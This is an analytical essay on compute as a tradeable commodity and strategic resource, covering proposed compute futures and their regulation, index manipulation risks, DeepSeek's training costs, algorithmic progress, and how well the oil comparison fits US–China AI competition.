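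Compute futures have natural traders on both sides, since data centre owners want protection from falling rents and developers want protection from rising ones. Futures on almonds, California's most valuable crop, had them too, but failed because the industry struggled to agree on a standard and the market attracted too few speculators, who take the other side of a trade when no hedger wants it. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has predicted that compute futures could be worth $100 trillion or more. He multiplied a $10 trillion forecast for the compute industry in 2030 by the usual ratio of futures to industry size in other commodities, so his figure depends on compute futures succeeding as those markets did.

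### A good nobody can store

An hour on a chip is lost if nobody uses it, as *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out. A developer can keep what the compute produced, such as a trained model, but can't save the GPU-hours to sell next year. This makes compute unlike money, which people can save, although CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* repeats Altman's comparison of the two.

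This changes how traders work out a fair price. Suppose wheat costs $6.00 a bushel and storing it for six months costs 30 cents, including interest. The six-month future can't stay far above $6.30, because a trader could buy wheat now, sell the future, store the wheat and keep the difference. In symbols,

*F* ≤ *S* + *c*

where *F* is the futures price, *S* the price today and *c* the cost of storage and interest. Nobody can do this trade with compute, so today's rent puts no such limit on the futures price. That price depends instead on what traders expect the rent to be and on how much they will pay to avoid the risk of being wrong.

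Electricity is also hard to store, and the CFTC notes that people must use it as they need it. Traders still buy and sell electricity futures in large amounts, so a commodity doesn't have to be storable to have a futures market. The main obstacle to trading compute as a commodity is probably standardisation, which is much less of a problem for electricity.

In *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), Federico Bandi, a finance professor at Johns Hopkins University, draws on a 2002 paper on electricity by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon. They found that futures tend to cost more than the expected price of power when sudden price spikes are likely. Companies that sell power at a fixed rate lose heavily in a spike and will pay extra to avoid that loss. AI companies that sell flat-rate subscriptions are in a similar position, though BCG reports that several moved towards metered prices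 in 2026.

Many computing jobs can wait, which gives compute one advantage over electricity. AI companies already offer half-price service to customers who agree to wait up to a day for an answer, which moves work out of busy hours. Delaying jobs this way can't help much with a shortage that lasts for months.

Bandi also argues that the price of compute depends on the cost of chips and energy and on the value of what people do with AI, so futures could "aggregate and reveal information" about where AI is heading. He estimates that the compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The lower end looks more plausible, because the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's count would bring in about $360 billion if they all earned $2.40 an hour all year.

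A customer who reserves capacity also depends on the seller staying in business. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats the risk of the seller failing as part of the price of a reservation. Wheat in a warehouse still exists if the dealer goes bankrupt, but next year's GPU-hours may not. CME's futures would protect a developer against a rise in rental prices but would not replace a failed supplier.

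### Who could move the price?

*AI Token Futures Market* compares Nvidia to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and says its decisions largely determine prices. Nvidia does have power over the price of new chips. But Dune, a data company, reports that the hourly rent for an H100 implied by Kalshi's markets rose from about $1.70 in March 2026 to about $2.75 in August. The H100 was four years old by then, so demand explains the rise better than Nvidia's price list. Oil also has a large futures market despite OPEC's influence.

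Cloud companies are a more immediate worry because they supply both the compute and some of the prices used in an index. The CFTC asks how an exchange would stop a provider from changing its posted rate, moving capacity between marketplaces, or refusing to trade while an index company is collecting data.

The three-company example shows why the CFTC asks about manipulation. Suppose the third company secretly holds 1,000 futures contracts and raises its posted price from $3.00 to $3.60 for the month. Even if it loses all its customers, it loses only about $18,000 in rent, at 200 GPU-hours a day. The simple average rises from $2.60 to $2.80, and the company gains $146,000 on its futures.

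That trick would lose money if the index were weighted by completed deals. With no rentals at $3.60, the third company would drop out of the index, the weighted average would fall from $2.48 to $2.35, and the company's futures would lose about $95,000. The company could instead rent its 200 hours to a friendly firm at $5.00, which would raise the weighted average to $2.88. Ornn's index relies on completed transactions, so it prevents the first trick but is still open to this kind of manipulation.

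Real indices use many more prices than this example, so they would be harder to manipulate. The risk of manipulation is greatest if the futures market becomes much larger than the rentals behind the index. An exchange would need to see those rentals to spot a false one, and the CFTC asks whether it should require exchanges to arrange access to the data.

### The wait for approval

CME Group (2026) planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October, subject to review. American exchanges can often list a product one business day after certifying that it follows the rules, according to Argus Media, and the CFTC rarely intervenes. But that summer it blocked a CME oil contract that would have traded around the clock. The CFTC then asked for comments on compute until 20 October, two weeks after the planned launch. Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that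 CME wouldn't have approval in time.

Duffy questioned why CME faced a "long review" when Kalshi already offered something similar, Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. CME had already sued the CFTC in June for letting Kalshi list bitcoin futures with no end date, according to Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval*.

Duffy has a point, since Kalshi's bets depend on the same kind of index and raise the same questions about manipulation. But CME's contracts could attract much larger positions, and companies might use their prices in ordinary leases, so a mistake would do more harm. That justifies a longer review of CME's contracts, but it doesn't explain why Kalshi's could trade before the CFTC had answers to its questions.

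On 23 October, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By 29 October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). It doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

### Hedging and the "AI race"

When the CFTC published its questions, chairman Michael Selig said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) quotes his full statement, in which he also promised a "gold standard" for trading the commodity behind the "intelligence economy". The CFTC could cite Trump's AI Action Plan, which recommends improving the financial market for compute to help start-ups and academics.

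Don Wilson, who founded the trading firm DRW, argues that hedging tools would lower the cost of capital and make American AI more competitive (Kutler 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). A bank that lends for a data centre worries that rents will fall before the owner repays the loan. If the owner has sold futures, its income is more predictable, and the bank may charge less interest. DRW backs Silicon Data, so Wilson would gain if CME's contracts succeeded.

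The effect on costs would probably be modest. At the H100's release price, 1,000 chips cost $34 million, and lowering the interest rate on a loan for that amount by one percentage point would save $340,000 a year. Rented all year at $2.40 an hour each, the same chips would earn $21 million. The saving is only 1.6% of that revenue, though it could matter to a small cloud company with thin profits.

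Selig's claim that America can't win without this market is hard to defend. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute without one, and its largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction from profits. Augment, which comments on private share markets, says the leading AI developers have locked in supply for years and are largely unaffected by hourly rental prices. Start-ups that rent by the hour and smaller cloud companies that finance the hardware are the most exposed to those prices.

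A futures market might help those start-ups survive a price rise, which fits the Action Plan's aim. It wouldn't lower the average rent by much, so an academic who can't afford a GPU at $2.40 would gain little from locking in that price for next year.

### Would trading make compute less strategic?

A liquid market could make compute less of an advantage for companies. If anyone could buy it at a known price, as Carr assumed in 2003, a firm would gain little from a private deal with a cloud provider. But the planned futures settle in cash, so large developers would still have good reason to secure the machines themselves. In a severe shortage, the developer in the example might receive $438,000 and still be unable to rent 1,000 connected chips, while a rival with a long-term lease kept working.

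Governments are unlikely to lose interest in compute just because it has a market price. They still stockpile oil and restrict grain exports in bad years, although traders have bought and sold both for generations. Compute is harder to stockpile, since a reserve would consist of idle chips that lose value every year.

A public price could give governments more reason to intervene. Officials would see a shortage within days instead of hearing about it from executives with their own interests. They could also watch how rental prices moved after a change in export controls, though anyone who knew about the decision in advance could trade on it. The CFTC already asks what warnings small investors should get about such a "geopolitically sensitive commodity".

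A reliable price would also help governments value public compute. At $2.40 an hour, a year's use of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs would be worth about $115 million. British ministers could compare that figure with the value of what the system's users produce, or with the cost of paying for them to rent chips elsewhere.

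## Is compute really the bottleneck, and is the comparison with oil sound?

Traders want to price compute like any other input, but many officials think it matters far more. IAPS made the strongest short case for the officials' view in a 2025 essay comparing compute to oil. It argued that compute is scarce and useful to both economies and armies, that a few countries and companies hold most of it, and that governments can control it.

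The essay's main historical example is the Second World War, when Germany and Japan couldn't produce or buy enough oil, especially after the United States cut off Japan in 1941, while the Allies had plenty. IAPS points out that the production of leading AI chips is even more concentrated than oil production. It adds that more training compute has correlated with better models for over a decade, and that no company working towards advanced AI has ever felt it had enough compute.

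### The four properties today

American technology companies are spending about 2% of GDP on compute this year, which shows its economic value. The evidence of its military value is weaker. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that an army relying on AI from abroad could lose access in a crisis, when providers might have to ration it. They also note that Iran's state news agency claimed in March 2026 that Iranian forces had targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. If that is true, Iran considered the data centre worth attacking. But an army can still fight without AI chips, while its tanks can't run without fuel, so the wartime comparison with oil is mostly a forecast.

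Concentration is the best supported of the four properties. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

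American controls limit China's access to computing power, but Chinese developers have found ways around them. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three ways they have drawn on American technology: smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models, which they use as training data. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved against all three. American decisions can still greatly affect Chinese supply. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

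Compute is also scarce at present, as the rise in H100 rental prices between March and August 2026 showed. But scarcity is the property most likely to disappear, because it lasts only while demand grows faster than factories can expand.

### What DeepSeek's figures include

The best-known challenge to the case for compute came from DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Ball (2025) called R1 the first model to publicly match OpenAI's o1. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

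DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run used 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed for China, for a little under two months. The figure covers the final training of the model, including the later stages that taught it to handle long texts and follow instructions, but leaves out earlier research, test runs and salaries. Buying the chips alone would have cost about $70 million if H800s cost as much as H100s did at release.

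DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, calculated in the same way. That figure excludes the cost of V3.

The often-quoted $5.6 million is a fair measure of what one training run cost, but not of what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek. According to the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), the company combined many small improvements in software and training with in-house expertise and careful chip buying, rather than making a single breakthrough. It still needed advanced chips, which it got through gaps and delays in the export controls.

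V3 still took much less compute to train than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about six times as much. But V3 came out 21 months later, so the saving has to be judged against how much less compute training should have needed by then.

### How fast algorithms improve

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year, to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, but that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

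If compute needs halve every eight months, they fall sixfold in 21 months, which is almost exactly the difference in compute between GPT-4 and V3. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. But the trend explains most of a result that investors treated as a shock.

The rate is disputed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year in the compute needed for a given ability. A task that needs a giant cluster today would need a thousandth as much compute in about six years at the lowest rate, or in 20 months at the highest.

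Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found one reason why the estimates vary so much. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

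They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They defined a function *f*(*C*) such that a new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match what the old one achieves with compute *C*. For most improvements, *f* was about the same at every scale they tested, but for the transformer it grew with scale. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one, and they estimated a factor of 77 at the scale of leading training runs in 2017.

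By extending these curves, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Both save more as training runs get larger, so better algorithms have helped the companies with the most compute more than they have helped small ones. The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the estimates for leading models rest on a long extrapolation. If the estimates are right, algorithms and compute are less like substitutes than DeepSeek's story suggests.

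Comparisons between recent models suggest the opposite. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on it is roughly eight points.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
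| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute to train as R1 and scored about the same. GPT-5 did slightly better than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and R1 makes up for some of its smaller training compute by reasoning at length before it answers, but these caveats are unlikely to account for differences this large.

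Training compute alone isn't a bottleneck, if that means an input whose shortage makes adding other inputs nearly useless, because OpenAI got further than xAI with less of it. But a developer with good methods still does better with more compute, and nobody has yet led the field without a lot of it.

### Does scarcity breed innovation?

A week after R1's release, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate. The shortage forced Chinese engineers to use chips carefully, while American companies with plenty of them had little reason to. "Scarcity fosters innovation," he wrote. He thought China would inevitably learn to make its own advanced chips, and would then have both the hardware and the better methods.

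IAPS replied that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips, companies would sell theirs, and universities would produce more of the new algorithms. Since then, Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips and Washington has put a tariff on some imported chips, but neither did so because it thought scarcity was good for its own developers.

The IAPS reply also answers a stronger claim than Villasenor made, since scarcity can push engineers towards efficiency and still leave them worse off overall. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answers his actual argument better. It points out that American companies work hard on efficiency too, as small models like Claude 3.5 Haiku show, and that a shortage of compute also limits the experiments researchers run to find better methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers with far more chips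 could use them too.

The other reply, like Nadella's in 2025, is that developers use whatever they save to build larger models and serve more users. Demand has grown since then, which fits that view but doesn't prove it, because demand could have grown for other reasons, such as better products.

The two views make different predictions. If efficiency is making compute less important, developers with few chips should catch up as methods improve, and demand for chips should eventually level off. If developers reinvest their savings, each improvement should increase total compute use, and those with the most chips should stay ahead.

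*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two measurements that would help: how much less compute a given ability needs each year, and how much more ability a given amount of compute produces. Researchers could make both measurements separately for Chinese and American developers, before and after the October 2022 controls. If Villasenor is right, Chinese methods should have improved faster relative to American ones after that date.

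For now they don't have the data. Epoch AI lists the training compute of most recent Claude and Gemini models as unknown. A fair test would also need to include the compute each company used for experiments and account for how much its model had learned from the outputs of other companies' models.

### Seven times the compute, seven months ahead

According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. At first sight, that lead seems small for a country with seven times as much compute as China. The Next Web (2026) similarly reported, citing Stanford's AI Index, that the United States had 23 times as much private investment in AI as China, but its best model led by less than 3%.

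The 3% figure means very little because the scores it compares have no natural zero. They come from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and ByteDance's 1,464. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The lag in months is more informative, and it is close to what one should expect. The compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far each year. Together, these raise effective compute 14-fold a year. Because growth is this fast, a developer who knew the same algorithms but had a seventh of the compute would be only about nine months behind.

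That calculation assumes that each country's largest training runs are proportional to its total compute, which is only roughly true. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies. It put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%, and argued that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project.

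Chinese models have also done better than their training compute would predict. Kimi K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, which by the same arithmetic should have put it a year behind. It was closer to seven months behind, since OpenAI's o3 had reached a similar score in April 2025. Training on American models' outputs may explain some of this, and if so, part of the compute behind a Chinese model was American.

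The recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the best models with freely downloadable parameters, many of them Chinese, have trailed the leaders by only four months since January 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightened access to chips and model outputs. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the chip restrictions.

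The Chinese and American AI industries also differ in capital, not just compute. Another Brookings article names a shortage of capital, alongside export controls, as a constraint on Chinese companies. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### Power and the cost of waiting

Some people in the industry think electricity is now scarcer than chips. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to price that shortage. It compares the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over 12 years, including the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and tax. The site earns $10 an hour for each of Nvidia's GB200 units, sells 70% of the available time and replaces its chips every four years. The results average two cases, one in which the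 site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts with its own gas generators.

| Change to the American site | Loss over its life |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

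The site is worth about $10 billion, so a year's delay costs about 5.5% of its value. Much of that result comes from the model's assumption that future income is discounted by 6% a year. At that rate, delaying all of a project's income and costs by a year reduces their value by 5.7%. A company that borrows at a higher rate would lose more. So would a developer whose rivals released better AI models in the meantime, a loss the estimate leaves out.

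The researchers say that their trends are more reliable than any single figure, and that customer demand matters more than anything they tested. A 5% increase in revenue would raise the site's value by 8.5%. They estimate, partly by judgement, that the time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

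The results show why companies will pay almost any price for electricity if they can have it soon. But usable compute requires both chips and electricity, so the results don't show that power has replaced compute as the bottleneck. An opinion piece from CEPA, a think tank, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and then lists chip factories, packaging, memory, power and grid connections as the constraints on compute itself. Calling compute the bottleneck summarizes that list without identifying which item a government should fix.

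The bottleneck differs between countries. China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that this could help China narrow the gap in AI. The extra electricity hasn't so far given China much compute, because the country is short of chips. At Microsoft, Nadella worried about having chips but too little power to run them.

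### Memory, people and data

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on China's own chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically, that figure would rise to only about 11%.

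It is harder to assess whether skilled people are a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that AI companies' staff numbers have grown 2- to 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its compute per employee is probably rising every year. That suggests companies find adding chips easier or more worthwhile than adding people.

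A few people can also matter far more than their share of the payroll. The transformer, which came from a single paper, accounts for roughly 70% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, on the same logarithmic scale. No amount of compute would have achieved those gains with the older design. Governments can't produce such ideas on demand, but they can affect where researchers live. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford's finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle. China already produces more doctorates in science and engineering each year than the United States does.

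Compute can replace data more easily than it can replace other inputs, for example through synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The outputs of a stronger model are an exception, because only its owner can supply them in large amounts. This gives American labs some control over a rival's data as well as its chips.

### Where the oil comparison fails

Geology determines where oil can be produced, whereas chips are made in factories, so their supply can grow very quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, a rate of growth no oil producer could match. Chip production is concentrated today because it depends on know-how and investment, but both can spread, though slowly.

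Compute also loses value far faster than stored oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an industry estimate that depreciation on chips and servers costs the owner of an AI data centre about seven times as much each year as electricity. Monthly revenue at the site they discuss could fall from nearly $200 million to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips.

Oil and compute differ most in what happens after an embargo. Oil is used up when it is burned, so a country without new supplies eventually runs out. Chips keep working, so an embargo only stops a country from adding more. That still matters a great deal in a market that triples every year, because a country with 10% of the world's compute and no new chips would have about 3% after one year and 1% after two. But it would still have all its original chips, and could keep running its existing models and any new ones that fit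 on them.

A provider that rents out computing power can cut off a customer in another country within minutes, faster than any oil embargo takes effect. A restriction that acts slowly on a country that owns its chips can therefore be immediate for one that rents them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting even a single-digit share of the world's compute could gain something like OPEC's power if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. A sudden loss would hurt in a tight market, but at 2025's growth rate the industry adds 5% to its stock in a little over two weeks. OPEC can also sell the oil it withholds later, whereas computing time that goes unused is lost. Carrying out the threat would also mean seizing or idling machines that mostly belong to foreign companies, which would then build elsewhere.

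The example of 1941 shows that an embargo can provoke a war, a risk the IAPS essay leaves out. Japan responded to the embargo by going to war within months, partly to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. A country that seized Taiwan's chip factories would probably gain much less, since they need foreign machines, materials and software to keep running, but it might still prefer that nobody had them.

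### Steel and electricity

IAPS also compares compute to steel production capacity, which fits the supply of chips better than oil does. Steel mills mattered in wartime because they let a country keep building ships and tanks instead of relying on those it already had. Similarly, a government worried about the long run should care more about who can make chips and memory than about how many chips it holds this year. But steel production is less concentrated than chip production, since dozens of countries can make steel. A steel embargo also takes longer to do harm than a chip embargo, because rails and ships last for decades.

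Electricity is a better comparison than oil for how people use compute. Both electricity and compute come from expensive equipment, go to waste if nobody uses them immediately, and have uses in almost every industry. Chinese planners already treat them alike. But a power station lasts for decades and uses technology that many countries can buy, whereas a leading data centre needs new chips every few years from a supply chain with very few companies. Compute is also easier to import. An office in Nairobi can use a model running in Texas with a delay of a fraction of a second, but it cannot get its electricity from there.

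| | Oil | Steel capacity | Electricity | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits supply | Deposits and wells | Mills, ore and fuel | Power stations and grids | Chip factories, memory and power |
| How long the asset lasts | Until someone burns it | Decades | Decades | About four years at its best use |
| Effect of an embargo | Stocks run down | No new mills or parts | Imports stop at once | No new chips, and rented access stops at once |

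Comparing compute to oil is still useful for understanding diplomacy, because in both cases a few suppliers can refuse a buyer who has no good alternative. But the comparison is misleading about timing, and it encourages governments to think of compute as something to accumulate.

### Laboratories and whole economies

The evidence that compute is a bottleneck comes mostly from companies competing to build the best model. Each needs as much compute as its rivals, so the amount it needs rises whenever they get more. This evidence doesn't show that compute is also the bottleneck for a country that wants its hospitals, banks and factories to use AI.

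Suppose a country has 30 million workers, and each uses a 100-billion-parameter model to process 10,000 tokens a day, enough for a few dozen short questions and answers. This would take about 1,700 H100s, assuming 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and chips running at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier training example. Isambard-AI has three times as many GPUs. Real services need spare capacity for busy hours and usually run less efficiently, but a medium-sized country could obtain even several times that number. Its companies can also rent computing power instead.

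At that level of use, other things will hold an economy back before compute does. Companies have to find tasks that AI does reliably, connect it to their own records, retrain staff and change how they work. A national supercomputer helps little with any of this. China's strategy relies partly on this difference between having computing power and putting AI to use. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, describes how Chinese developers publish their models or sell access at a steep discount, so that companies adopt them widely and the developers improve them faster. A model several months behind the leader may be good enough for processing invoices.

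Adoption doesn't remove the advantage of having compute, because someone still has to run the models. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices explain part of that gap, and a shortage of chips to serve paying customers may explain some of the rest.

Demand for compute would also grow if AI agents took over long tasks. An agent that works all day can easily process a million tokens. If each of the 30 million workers had one, the country would need about 174,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's AI compute. One country could still manage that. But if all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers had one, they would need about 21 million H100s, more than the 17.1 million equivalents that Stanford HAI counts today. IAPS expects compute to become directly convertible into many kinds of mental work. If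 that happens before supply catches up, compute could limit whole economies as it now limits laboratories.
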